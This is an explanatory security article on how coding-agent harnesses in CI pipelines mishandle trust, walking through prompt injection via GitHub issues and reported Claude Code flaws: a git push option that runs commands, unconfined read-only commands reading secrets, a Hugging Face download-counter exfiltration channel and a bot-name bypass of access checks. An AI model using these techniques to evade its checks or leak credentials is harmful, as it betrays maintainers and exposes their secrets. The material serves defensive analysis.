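# Harness vulnerabilities in AI coding agents: how trusted components turn attacker-influenced input into code execution

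## How a coding agent's harness works in a build pipeline, and where trust goes wrong

A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands and propose changes to a software project. The model only produces text. The program, called the harness, builds the prompt (the text that the model receives), offers the model a set of tools, checks each tool call that the model proposes and carries out the calls that pass. Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex are all harnesses. Sarig (2026), in *Your Agent Harness Has More Privilege Than Your Agent*, lists the usual parts: a loop that calls the model repeatedly, a registry of tools, a manager for the context, a permissions layer, a session log, and hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, such as just before a tool call.

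Programmers first used these agents at their own desks and approved actions as they went. Many projects now also run them in continuous integration (CI) pipelines, where nobody is at the keyboard to approve actions. These pipelines are automated jobs that build, test, label or publish software when something happens in a repository, the shared store of a project's code. During 2026, security researchers disclosed several flaws in which one part of a harness or pipeline marked a stranger's input as safe, and a later part acted on that input with more power than the marking had allowed for. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Elad Meged of Novee Security found this pattern in tools from all three vendors.

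An issue triage agent is a good example of how a harness works. It reads new public issues and labels, deduplicates or answers them. This clerical-sounding job puts text from strangers on the same machine as the project's credentials.

### A stranger opens an issue

On GitHub, an issue is a post with a title and a body. In most public repositories, anyone with an account can open one to report a bug or request a feature. A maintainer can have jobs run automatically when an issue is opened by adding a workflow to the repository. A workflow is a file that names an event, the jobs it starts, and the permissions those jobs get. GitHub (2023) described a workflow as a program that starts automatically when a given event occurs, and concluded that if an outsider can start the program, whatever the outsider supplies, including the issue's title and body, is untrusted input.

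None of this requires AI. GitHub's *Trigger a workflow* gives an example that adds the label "triage" to every new issue. It runs one fixed command that takes only the web address from the issue, so the text a stranger writes there has no effect on what happens. An issue triage agent replaces the fixed command with a model that reads the text, so the text has to reach the model.

According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a run triggered by an issue uses the last commit on the default branch, the project's main line of code, and the workflow file must already exist there. The stranger therefore cannot edit the workflow or add files to the checkout, and controls only the wording of the issue.

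When a stranger proposes changes through a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository, GitHub gives the job a read-only credential and withholds the project's other secrets. A maintainer may also have to approve the run if the contributor is new. GitHub built those limits for strangers who submit code. Opening an issue submits no code, so GitHub treats the run it triggers as the project's own automation, with the permissions that the workflow file grants and any secrets that it names. But once a model reads the issue and can call tools, the issue's text can trigger some actions that previously required submitting code.

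### What the runner holds

A runner is the machine that executes a workflow's jobs. According to Microsoft, whose threat intelligence team studied Claude Code in this setting, a runner may receive the repository's contents, the text of issues and pull requests, environment variables, the workflow token, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and keys for other companies' services. GitHub's own runners are fresh virtual machines that last for only one job. A self-hosted runner, which the project supplies, isn't guaranteed to be fresh, so hostile code from one job can remain for the next. GitHub's *Secure use reference* advises projects almost never to use self-hosted runners for public repositories.

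At the start of each job, GitHub creates a new workflow token, a credential named `GITHUB_TOKEN`. It works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job ends, after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. The workflow file can grant it read or write access to code, issues, pull requests and so on. GitHub recommends starting with read access to the code and adding more for the individual jobs that need it. An agent that labels issues needs write access to issues but not to code, though a maintainer can grant it both.

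Most agent jobs also hold an API key, which the harness uses to make paid calls to the model. Unlike the workflow token, this key usually isn't tied to one job or repository, so anyone who copies it can use it from any machine until the owner revokes it. Even a triage job with a read-only workflow token therefore tends to hold a secret worth stealing.

Jobs that need access to a cloud provider can use identity tokens from GitHub, through the OpenID Connect standard, instead of stored long-lived secrets. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the exchange. The project's maintainers first configure the cloud provider to specify which workflows may take on a given role. When a job runs, it requests a signed token describing the job from GitHub and presents that token to the provider. If the description matches the provider's conditions, the provider returns an access token that lasts only for the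 job.

The token describes the job, however, and doesn't identify who wrote the text the job is processing. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the token's contents, including the repository, branch, workflow, account that started the run, and kind of event. Providers usually check a summary field called the subject. For a run that neither comes from a pull request nor uses a named deployment environment, the subject consists of the repository and the branch. A run started by a stranger's issue therefore has the same subject as a run started by a maintainer's push to the main branch. If the workflow lets the triage job request an identity token, a provider that checks only the subject can't tell the two runs apart, even though the token also contains the event and the account.

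The link between caches and authority is less obvious. A cache saves files, typically downloaded packages, so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. As GitHub's *Dependency caching reference* explains, a job looks up a cache by its key, a string that often contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file listing the project's dependencies. If no key matches exactly, the job can accept one that starts the same way. A run on a side branch can restore caches saved by a run on the default branch, but not the other way around. Runs of different workflows on the same branch can share caches.

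The fingerprint in the key covers only the dependency list, so the stored files could be anything that the saving job put there. A job that restores a cache therefore relies on an unstated assumption that files saved under that name on that branch came from someone trusted. That assumption became unsafe once outsiders could influence jobs on the default branch. Until June 2026, a job could write to the cache whatever event triggered it, so a job influenced by an outsider could save altered files that a release job would later restore and run. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that a job can now only read the cache if an outsider can trigger the event and the run shares the default branch's cache. GitHub's examples are comments and certain pull-request events, but a newly opened issue appears to meet both conditions too.

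### How secrets travel between processes

GitHub explains that a secret gets from its store into a job because the workflow file passes it on, either as an input to a step or as an environment variable. The operating system determines what happens to the secret after that, and several of the 2026 cases depend on this behavior.

Each running program, or process, has an environment, which is a table of named values. When one process starts another, the new process gets a copy of the table unless the parent supplies a different one. Suppose a workflow places an API key in the harness's environment. When the harness starts a shell to run a command, the shell gets the key. If the shell then starts a test suite, the test suite and any third-party package it loads get the key too, even though no one decided that the test suite should have it.

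A harness can break this chain by starting its shell with a trimmed table, which engineers often call scrubbing. The child process then has no key in its own environment, but the parent keeps the key because it needs it to reach the model. Linux exposes each process's initial environment as a file that other processes under the same user account can normally read. So scrubbing protects the key only if the child cannot read the parent's file and every tool the model can call runs in a scrubbed child. Microsoft found that Claude Code scrubbed its shell's environment but ran its file-reading tool inside the harness's own process, where the key was.

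The runner redacts known secrets before they appear in logs. It relies largely on matching the exact value, so it doesn't redact a key that is missing a few characters. GitHub warns that it cannot guarantee redaction because there are many ways to transform a secret.

### From configuration to prompt

The job checks out the repository into a directory on the runner, called the workspace, and starts the harness there. Before contacting the model, the harness collects its configuration, which includes settings, hooks, connections to outside tools, and instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The tool connections often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for plugging tools into agents. Sarig points out that harnesses commonly search parent directories for instruction files too, and insert what they find into the system prompt, which carries standing instructions.

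According to HiddenLayer's *How Coding Agents Are Changing Application Risk* (2026), the harness then builds the context anew at run time from system prompts, templates, tool descriptions and definitions of reusable skills. For a triage run, the harness or the workflow adds the issue's title and body, perhaps with a warning that they come from an outsider.

By this point the vendor's instructions, the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's text are all parts of one sequence of words. A language model has nothing as firm as the grammar that a database or compiler uses to separate commands from data. It has learned to give some parts of a prompt more weight than others, and usually does, but not always. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. An attacker can cause this without talking to the agent directly, by leaving the text where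 the agent will read it, in an issue, a comment, a web page or a package's documentation.

Microsoft found attempts of this kind in public repositories, some inside HTML comments. GitHub hides these comments on an issue's web page, but the harness passes the raw text to the model. A maintainer reading the issue in a browser would see an ordinary bug report.

A harness for triage can't leave out untrusted material, because the agent's whole job is to read what strangers write. HiddenLayer argues more generally that coding agents are useful because they gather context from many places, so the problem is to keep untrusted content from influencing privileged actions. HiddenLayer sells security products and has a reason to stress the difficulty, but its argument seems hard to dispute for triage.

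### From a proposed call to a command

The model responds with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format. The tool might add a label through GitHub's API, read a file or run a shell command. Nothing happens outside the model until the harness has checked the call against its rules. These may include an allowlist (tools, commands or network hosts that the agent may use without asking), a list of calls to refuse and built-in assumptions about which commands are harmless. If the call passes, a shell or an API client carries it out on the runner. The harness adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating the loop until the model proposes no more calls.

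On a programmer's own machine, the rules can allow an action, deny it, or have the harness ask the user. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before it edits files or runs commands that can modify the system, but runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, without asking. When an interactive session starts in a new folder, the harness also shows a dialog asking the user whether to trust that folder.

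A CI pipeline runs the harness in headless mode, with no interactive user. According to Anthropic's documentation, a headless session shows no trust dialog and no approval prompts for a project's MCP servers. Unless the operator turns on "bare mode", the session runs the hooks in the project's settings and connects to those servers, even in a folder that nobody has trusted. Anthropic recommends bare mode for scripts and plans to make it the default.

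In headless mode, rules set in advance decide each tool call, and Claude Code denies any call that would have needed a person's approval if nothing else settles it. Headless mode therefore differs from auto-approve mode, in which the harness runs tool calls without confirmation. In practice the difference shrinks, because the agent needs certain commands to do its job and the operator approves them beforehand. The operator gives that one approval before seeing the commands' arguments, and it replaces every judgement a person would have made later. Anthropic also offers a mode in which a classifier reviews most actions in the person's place, and a locked-down mode that permits only pre-approved calls and the built-in read-only commands.

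Google now handles folder trust differently. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, if Gemini CLI cannot ask the user and the folder is untrusted, it stops with an error unless a command-line flag or an environment variable grants trust for the session. A workflow that needs to get past the error will set that variable, so every later run will start with the folder already trusted.

A person approving an agent's commands can see the command, the folder and any strange turn in the conversation together, and can notice when they don't fit, although a developer tired from dozens of prompts will approve nearly anything. Automated rules can check only the information their author thought to pass to them.

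### The trust handoff

Each of these stages makes decisions that later stages rely on, such as "this command only reads," "this folder belongs to the project," or "this run started with someone who has permission." Such a decision, explicit or implied, is a trust label, and a trust handoff is the point where one component relies on a label that another component issued. Handoffs are normal, and software in which every part rechecked everything would be slow and probably no safer.

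The flaw occurs when component A labels a value *v* safe under some assumption, and component B then uses *v* with authority that the assumption did not cover. Let *P*(*v*) be what A establishes about *v*, and let *Q*(*v*) be what must be true for B's use of *v* to be acceptable, given what B can do. The handoff is flawed if an outsider can produce a *v* for which *P*(*v*) holds but *Q*(*v*) fails, and is otherwise sound.

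A handoff can be unsound even when *P* is true, and a reviewer who reads only the checker will then find nothing wrong. A sound handoff can also become unsound without a code change on either side if someone gives B a more powerful credential, because *Q* then becomes harder to satisfy. The value *v* can be text, a folder, a cache entry or the record of who started a run.

Almost any security bug can be described as a failed assumption, so a definition this broad could cover the whole subject. It is useful only when one can name the two components, the label and the assumption. A workflow that prints a secret into a public log and a harness with no check at all both have serious problems, but neither involves a handoff.

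Suppose a project lets its triage agent add labels to issues, but only labels that begin with `area-`, such as `area-docs`. Only maintainers may add the `approved` label. The harness gives the model a tool called `tag`, and before each call a checker tests whether the argument begins with `area-`.

The program behind `tag` is older than the agent and, for convenience, accepts several labels separated by commas. When the model proposes the argument `area-docs,approved`, the checker treats it as a single label, matches the `area-` prefix and allows it. The program then splits the argument at the comma and attaches both `area-docs` and `approved`. GitHub accepts both because the workflow token can attach any label in the repository.

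Here *v* is the argument and A is the checker. *P* is "the text begins with `area-`", which is true. B is the labelling program together with its token, and *Q* is "every label in the text begins with `area-`", which is false. Going from *P* to *Q* relied on the unwritten assumption that one argument names one label. Each component would pass its own tests. If the project also has a release job that publishes whatever has the label `approved`, this handoff's output becomes the input to another, where an error has more serious consequences than a wrong label.

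The project could make the checker refuse commas, but that would stop working if the author of `tag` made it accept semicolons too, not knowing that a checker depends on the old behaviour. A sturdier fix would be to split the text once, check each label, and pass the list to a program that does no further splitting.

Anthropic's documentation contains a real example that is equally harmless. A Claude Code permission rule can allow every command that begins with `git diff` followed by a space, which covers `git diff` with any arguments. Without the space, the rule also matches `git diff-index`, a separate command, because the rule compares characters while Git compares whole words.

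### Three older ideas

Computer security had names for most of these problems long before coding agents existed. The closest precedent is in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at the timesharing company Tymshare. Customers there could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

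Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. Refusing all names in other directories would have blocked legitimate uses, and refusing the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. He notes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators granted the licence. He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

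Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would supply a capability for the output file, the operators would supply a separate one for the statistics file, and a file's name alone would not give access to it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues that AI agents will make confused deputies more common and that capabilities are the tool for managing them. A triage agent is a good example of a confused deputy, since it acts on a stranger's request with the maintainers' token.

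The remedy is harder to carry over to coding agents. Hardy's compiler had two separate requests, and the difficulty was attaching the right authority to each. A prompt mixes the requests together, so the harness often cannot determine whose request a tool call carries out. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* was the first to formally define what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. It related that definition to information-flow integrity, which is roughly the property that untrusted inputs do not influence trusted results. A triage agent cannot fully have this property, because a stranger's words are meant to influence the labels it applies. Designers can still restrict which results those words may influence, and a workflow token that can only write to issues is a crude way to do so.

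Another old idea is the gap between time of check and time of use, in which somebody changes the facts after a program checks a condition but before it acts on it. In the textbook case, a program checks whether a user may write to a file, and the user swaps the file for a link to a different one before the program opens it. On one computer the gap lasts a fraction of a second, but in a pipeline it can last as long as it takes a maintainer to read an issue and start the agent. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a case in which a maintainer authorised a run, and a collaborator without write access then got later material into it by moving the cutoff that should have excluded it.

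The gap can also last for years. The subject field in GitHub's identity tokens used to identify a repository and its owner only by name. If an owner gave up a name and somebody else registered it, the new owner could produce the same subject, and a cloud provider's old condition would still match it. GitHub now includes permanent ID numbers in the subject for repositories created after 15 July 2026. Older repositories keep the previous format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

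A third related problem is a parser mismatch, in which two programs apply different grammars to the same characters, as happened with the comma in `area-docs,approved`. GitHub's *Script injections* documents the standard pipeline version, which predates agents. A workflow contains a short shell script with a placeholder for a pull request's title. GitHub Actions first replaces the placeholder with the title as plain text, and the shell then reads the finished script. A quotation mark in the title can end the string early, and the shell treats what follows as a command. GitHub's preferred fix is to put the title in an environment variable, so that the script's text stays fixed and the shell receives the title as a value.

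Harnesses are prone to this problem because many of their permission rules check shell commands as text. Sarig, whose company sells protection for harnesses, expects inventive input to get past such checks. Sarig has a commercial interest in that claim, but shells do have a complex grammar, and each program a shell starts has its own syntax for options, so a checker would have to know them all.

The three ideas describe different ways for *P* and *Q* to diverge. In a parser mismatch, A and B interpret *v* differently. In a timing gap, they would interpret it the same way, but *v*, or the thing it refers to, has changed since A checked it. In a confused deputy, *v* and its interpretation can stay the same, but B's authority comes from someone other than the person who supplied *v*. Real cases mix these problems. For instance, the parser mismatch in the labelling example does damage only because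 the program is also a confused deputy.

### A persuaded model and a mistaken harness

Reports about coding agents often label every failure as prompt injection, whether an outsider manipulated the model or the harness's own logic was wrong. These two failures have different causes and need different fixes.

An attacker can succeed by persuading the model, even if the harness makes no error. Microsoft describes a fork of a large documentation project where an AI bot answered new issues and had tools to search the repository, read files and open pull requests. An issue disguised as a feature request led the bot to add hidden hostile markup to a page and propose the change. Every tool worked as intended, no component mislabelled anything, and a better command checker would have made no difference, though one can fault the maintainers for giving the bot those tools without oversight.

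An attacker can also run code without persuading the model. If a workflow checks out a stranger's branch and starts a headless agent inside it without bare mode, the hooks in that branch's settings will run, according to Anthropic. A hook is an ordinary command that the harness executes, possibly before the model receives any input, so the attack doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The triage run is safe from this route because its workspace comes from the default branch. It is debatable whether running a branch's hooks is a flaw in the harness or a documented default that puts the burden on workflow authors.

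Many cases need both failures. The stranger's text gets the model to propose a call it should not make, and the harness then passes that call when it should have stopped it. The labelling example is one of these cases if the suggestion of `area-docs,approved` came from the issue.

The distinction matters because the model and the harness behave differently under repeated attempts. A model resists an attack only with some probability, and an attacker can easily open another issue. If a certain kind of text works on a model once in a hundred tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures may do better than that, while a maintainer who spots the pattern can stop the attempts early. A deterministic check gives the same answer to the same input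 every time, so anyone who knows an input that defeats it can use that input reliably until the check is fixed. A correct fix then holds however persuasive the next issue is. Better models will make the combined cases rarer, but they won't fix flaws in the harness.

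## Claude Code's command checks: three fixes and three new assumptions

Elad Meged of Novee Security, whose AI agents carry out penetration tests, presented three flaws in Claude Code at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Witts reports that Meged found the second and third flaws after Anthropic had patched the one before. Anthropic released the patches over about three months, the last in June. Meged attacked Anthropic's own repository in its default configuration, so Anthropic could not attribute the flaws to a customer's misconfiguration.

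The attacks used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's package for running Claude Code in GitHub workflows. In agent mode, the workflow's author writes the prompt and picks the tools. In tag mode, someone mentions `@claude` on an issue, and the package's defaults determine which tools the agent may use. Meged chose tag mode because Anthropic wrote those defaults. At the time, the defaults pre-approved the tools for reading, editing and writing files, plus a few git commands, including `git push`.

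All three attacks require the attacker to persuade the model and the harness's checks to fail. Meged largely assumed the model would cooperate, noting that Anthropic warns of prompt injection in its documentation for the action and concedes that attackers can bypass its filter for hidden text. The harness's checks were therefore the real barrier.

### A git option that names a program

A rule that approves `git push` in advance also approves whatever follows those two words. Anthropic's engineers plainly saw this danger and put 23 checks between the model's proposed command and the shell. claude-code-inspect's *Bash 27-Layer Security*, an independent analysis of the harness's source code, lists them in a table of 25 rows that share 23 numbered codes. Most of the checks look for ways to hide a second command inside the first, such as separators, pipes, redirections, control characters, unusual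 Unicode spaces, and substitutions in which the shell runs a command and inserts its output. When a check finds something, the harness asks the user for approval, which in a CI pipeline amounts to a refusal.

One `git push` option specifies the program that git starts at the receiving end. This is useful when a server keeps that program in an unusual place. But if the receiving repository is on the same machine, git starts the program itself through a shell, so whoever controls the option's value can execute commands on the runner.

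Such an option need not contain any suspicious characters. The path to a program looks like any other path, and it is dangerous because of how git interprets the option before it. Meged found that meaning in git's manual; it isn't part of the shell's grammar. The search for dangerous characters correctly established that the shell would start only git, but the harness also treated that result as proof that git would start no other program, which was false.

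A better parser would not have helped much. *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection*, another independent reading of the code, describes how Anthropic was already moving from text patterns to a parser. The newer code turns a command into a tree, refuses any structure it doesn't recognise, and produces a clean list of words. The old checks kept running beside it, and the harness logged cases where the two disagreed. But that list still contains the git option and its value, and a rule that approves `git push` still matches it. To refuse the command, the harness would need an entry recording that git executes this option's value.

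Claude Code had entries of that kind for the shell itself. *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection* describes a list of roughly 20 commands that run their arguments as code, and a table of others that evaluate quoted text a second time. Doing the same for git would mean reviewing the options of every git subcommand, and every other program that an operator might approve would need the same review.

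Researchers had already found similar holes. Flatt Security's *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* describes a blocklist that refused an option of a different git command that also names a program to run. Git accepts shortened option names, but the blocklist covered only the full one. SpecterOps' *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (2025) reprints patterns from a later version. One pattern allowed almost any text after `git status`, as long as the text contained none of a set of shell characters. The author looked for a permitted command with an argument that fitted its pattern but still ran code, and found one. Several open-source agents filter commands in much the same way.

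Accounts of Meged's finding differ on one detail. 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 원격실행 결함, 앤트로픽 “설계대로” 해명*, a report for the Korean news site Wikitree, says the validator removed single-quoted text before running the 23 checks. Witts says only that the validator treated the option as a harmless string.

The code analyses mostly support 송. *How Claude Code Defends Against Bash Injection* explains that Claude Code removes quotes before running the 23 checks because pattern matching needs this to pick out a command's structure. But the removal didn't affect every check. According to claude-code-inspect, one check rejects control characters anywhere in the original command, and another looks for line breaks inside quotes. The checks that might have caught a command hidden in the option's value were those for separators, pipes and dangerous variables, and they covered only unquoted text.

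As 송 notes, leaving out single-quoted text is correct by the shell's own rules, because the shell takes such text literally. But the shell then drops the quotation marks and passes the bare value to git. When git passes that value to a second shell, which the validator did not model, that shell treats the unquoted text as a command. Both accounts can therefore be right. A plain path would have passed the checks even if the validator had kept quoted text, and leaving that text out explains how a longer command could also pass.

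Meged used this finding to execute code on the runner and, in the demonstration, to send the workflow token, the Anthropic API key and the workflow's other secrets off the machine. According to 송, an issue from an account with no rights in the repository was enough to start the attack. SC Media adds that an attacker might also have been able to modify the repository.

Anthropic's fix removed general shell access, including `git push`, from tag mode's defaults. A short explicit list of commands remained, along with tools for reading and searching files in the workspace. Removing the approved command closed the route much more reliably than adding a twenty-fourth check would have. 송 reports that the finding has no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and that the fix has no published version number, so maintainers have to compare the defaults to tell whether an installation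 includes it.

### Two lists of read-only commands

Removing shell commands from the action's allowlist did not stop Claude Code from running its built-in read-only shell commands without asking. The list of more than 40 such commands is part of the program, so a workflow's author won't find it in any configuration file.

A second, shorter list in a different source file named the commands that could only open files inside the workspace. It covered `cat`, which prints a file, and `head` and `tail`, which print a file's first and last lines. It left out at least five commands that print a file with a small change, such as reversing the order of its lines. The harness therefore blocked `cat` from printing a file outside the workspace but let these other commands print it without prompting the user or checking the path.

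Let *R* be the set of commands that the harness runs without asking, and *C* the set that it confines to the workspace. The confinement holds only if every command in *R* that can print a file is also in *C*. A single omission exposes every file that the harness's user account can read. Nothing in the code enforced this condition. A programmer could add a harmless-looking command to *R* and forget to add it to *C*, and every existing test of `cat` would still pass.

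Commands with no entry in *C* were allowed because of the order in which the checks ran. claude-code-inspect reports that the harness applies its path limits first and tests whether a command is read-only several steps later. For a command missing from *C*, the path check evidently had no limits to apply and let the command continue, and the read-only test then approved it. The path check's only label was an implied one, that it had not stopped the command, and the later step treated this as meaning that the path was acceptable.

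Anthropic's newer parser, by contrast, rejects anything it doesn't recognise. If the path check had done the same, a missing entry would have inconvenienced a few users, who would probably have reported it within days. Instead, the mistake caused no visible symptoms and was found only when somebody looked for it.

When Meged reported the unconfined read, Anthropic replied that it fell outside the company's current threat model, the set of attacks it commits to resisting. Anthropic said it had never intended the path limit as a security barrier, but would be interested in a way to gain privileges or get data out.

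This position is reasonable on a programmer's own computer. The person running Claude Code can already open those files, and a stranger can't see output that appears only on that person's screen. The position is much weaker for a runner, where a stranger may choose which file to read. The limit also looks like a security measure from outside. claude-code-inspect describes the function as keeping commands away from files outside the project directory and counts it among the harness's security layers. An operator who had watched the harness refuse `cat` would surely conclude the same. A vendor may decide that a limit is only a convenience, but it has to tell people who might otherwise rely on it to protect secrets.

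Meged then came back with a way to get data out. The secrets were in the file through which Linux exposes a process's initial environment. Claude Code had a check for commands that mention this file, but Meged wrote the path in a form that the check's pattern didn't match and that the shell resolved to the same place. (Microsoft reached the same kind of file through the file-reading tool.)

To exfiltrate data, Meged used a feature of the action that writes tool call results to the run's summary page on GitHub, which anyone can view if the repository is public. The Hacker News (2026) also reported this channel when covering a separate flaw in the action. It said Claude was posting task summaries to a panel that anyone could see.

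This attack disclosed secrets but did not run the attacker's code, because the approved commands could only read. The disclosure may soon let the attacker do more than read, since anyone who steals a token with write access can change the repository from another machine while the token is valid.

Anthropic's second fix stopped file contents from getting out through the summary page but didn't change the file read itself. This was consistent with its reply, in which Anthropic had treated reading a file as acceptable and getting the contents out as a breach. Witts writes that all the vulnerabilities have been patched, but that can't straightforwardly include the unconfined read, which Anthropic had declined to call a vulnerability and which still worked when Meged began the next attack. The second fix also seems to have no CVE, since 송 counts two from Novee's whole project, one for Gemini CLI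 and one for the finding that came next.

### A download counter as an output channel

By this point the agent could still read the runner's secrets but had no obvious way to send them anywhere. It did have WebFetch, a tool that retrieves a web page and gives the text to the model. Claude Code enables WebFetch by default and normally asks permission before contacting a new site. It skips this step for about 98 hosts, including documentation sites, cloud providers, databases and package registries, so that an agent working alone can look things up.

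The permission function checked for these hosts first and approved any match immediately. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the approval therefore also skipped the restrictions an operator had set with Claude Code's `--allowedTools` option. An agent with a strict allowlist could still fetch pages from nearly a hundred sites.

Anthropic had guarded against the more obvious abuses. The tool followed redirects only within the same host, so a page on an approved site could not redirect the request to an attacker's server. The approved hosts also wouldn't accept uploads of stolen data from the tool. But the list consisted of sites considered reputable sources of documentation, and the harness used it to approve requests, which also send data out.

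Fetching a page sends its address to the host, and normally only the host's operator can look up which page was requested. Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, was on the list. Anyone can open an account there and publish a repository, and the site shows a public download count for each model, which goes up when someone requests a particular small file. A publisher can therefore learn that a fetch has happened without access to the site's logs.

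Suppose an attacker publishes two such repositories and gets the agent to fetch from one if a certain binary digit of a secret is 0, and from the other if it is 1. The attacker learns the digit by seeing which counter moves, so each fetch leaks one bit. With *n* repositories, each equally likely to be chosen, a fetch leaks log₂ *n* bits. Meged used 64 repositories, so each fetch leaked 6 bits, which is enough to identify one character from the 62 upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits. A secret of 40 such characters takes 40 fetches, compared with about 240 using only two repositories.

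Each of those requests is for a public file on a well-known site and contains no part of the secret, so a filter that scanned outgoing traffic for the key would find nothing. Arawa's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists the weakness partly under the standard category of covert storage channel, in which one party changes stored data and another reads a message from the change.

The method is slow and somewhat fragile. A model that picked the right repository 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would transmit a 40-character secret correctly in only about 45 per cent of runs (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). An attacker could repeat the attack and compare the results, so the errors slow it down but offer little protection. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record, adds that reliable exploitation requires a way to put untrusted content into Claude Code's context. Any stranger can do that if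 the agent reads public issues. An assessment attached to the record on 23 June 2026 lists exploitation as "none" and rates the attack as not automatable.

Anthropic had repaired the same part of WebFetch a few months before. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), published in February, describes a check for trusted domains that compared only the beginning of a string, so a stranger's domain could pass as a trusted one. In Meged's attack, the harness correctly identified the host as Hugging Face, but this didn't stop the attack because strangers can publish there.

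The third fix is the best documented. The flaw affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54, and Anthropic corrected it in 2.1.163. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* dates the patch to 17 June 2026 and credits Novee's report through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. The advisory attributes the flaw to approving Hugging Face by hostname alone, which covered every path on the site, including repositories that an attacker controls. That diagnosis is correct for Hugging Face. For the other hosts on the list, someone would have to check whether outsiders can publish there and whether they can find out when their pages are read, because neither can be determined from the hostname.

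### What the CVE covers

Of the three findings, only the download-counter one has a CVE, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists its main impact as unauthorised disclosure of information. The code execution came from the git option, which has no CVE. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, gives Claude Code a single row in a table of the findings, with remote code execution as the risk and CVE-2026-54316 as the response, so it is easy to read the CVE as covering all three.

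The flaw's two severity scores add to the confusion. Both use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Anthropic rated the flaw 6.0, or medium, under version 4, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 9.1, or critical, under version 3.1. 송 rightly warns against comparing the scores directly, because the versions use different formulas, but the raters also seem to disagree about the facts. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces the ratings behind the lower score, which are high for loss of confidentiality and none for loss of integrity or availability. Under version 3.1, a flaw that only discloses information cannot score above 8.6, so the 9.1 must include some direct damage to data or service, which the download counter did not cause. The lower score's ratings are closer to what Meged demonstrated, although they leave out what a thief could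 do with a stolen token.

Updating to 2.1.163 therefore deals with the download counter. A change in the action's defaults protects against the git option, but a maintainer can undo that protection by approving `git push` again in a workflow file, perhaps because the agent needs to push its own changes. Unless Anthropic has also updated the command checks to cover that option, such a workflow would be open to the original attack.

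## Claude Code's GitHub Action: deciding who may start the agent

Command checks matter only once an agent is running. Before that, Claude Code Action checks whether the account behind a GitHub event may start the agent. The basic rule is that only users with write access to the repository may do so. If the rule holds, a stranger can't get the model to read an issue unless a maintainer invokes Claude on it.

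In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) describes several ways around this rule. RyotaK reported the first flaw to Anthropic on 12 January 2026. RyotaK's employer, GMO Flatt Security, sells penetration tests and an AI security tool, but Anthropic's code changes and release notes support much of the account.

### An App that nobody installed

A GitHub App is a program with its own identity on GitHub. A repository's administrators install it and grant it permissions, and it acts under a name that ends in `[bot]`. The function that enforced the write-access rule first checked whether the account's name ended in `[bot]`. If it did, the function let the account through without looking up its permissions.

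The reasoning was that an App is present because an administrator installed it, which is roughly true of private repositories but not of public ones. Anyone can register an App, install it on their own repository, and use that installation's token to open an issue in someone else's public project, even if the project's owners never installed the App.

So the name correctly established that the account was an App (*P*). But starting the agent safely required that this repository's owners had chosen to trust that App (*Q*), which the name could not show. As a result, the action turned away a stranger who opened an issue from their own account but admitted the same stranger acting through an App they had created.

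### A second check with two purposes

Tag mode, in which someone mentions `@claude`, was safe from this trick because it also called a function that looked up the type of account that had caused the event on GitHub, and stopped unless the type was "User". Agent mode did not call this function.

The likely reason is that the two modes expect different callers. A mention normally comes from a person, but another bot's activity may legitimately start an agent-mode job, so a developer could easily see the human check as a nuisance there. In *fix*, the pull request that added the check to agent mode, ashwin-ant (2026) explains it only as a way to stop loops. Claude pushes a commit, which counts as a new event and starts Claude again. Runs in quick succession had got some users banned.

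A November 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation page *Security* (2025) gave a different reason, stating that Apps and bots could not trigger the action by default "for security reasons". The code did not yet block them in agent mode, so a maintainer who trusted the documentation would have been wrong about who could start the agent.

Anthropic merged the fix on 15 January, three days after the report. The release notes for version 1.0.30 describe it in one line that doesn't mention a security flaw. The omission may have been deliberate, since vendors often keep quiet until users have had time to update, but it also gave maintainers no reason to hurry. Some noticed the change only because their automation stopped. Ihor Solodrai, who works on test automation for the Linux kernel, wrote on 19 January that the project's AI code reviews had "unknowingly relied on the bug". Solodrai repaired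 them by listing the permitted bots in the `allowed_bots` setting.

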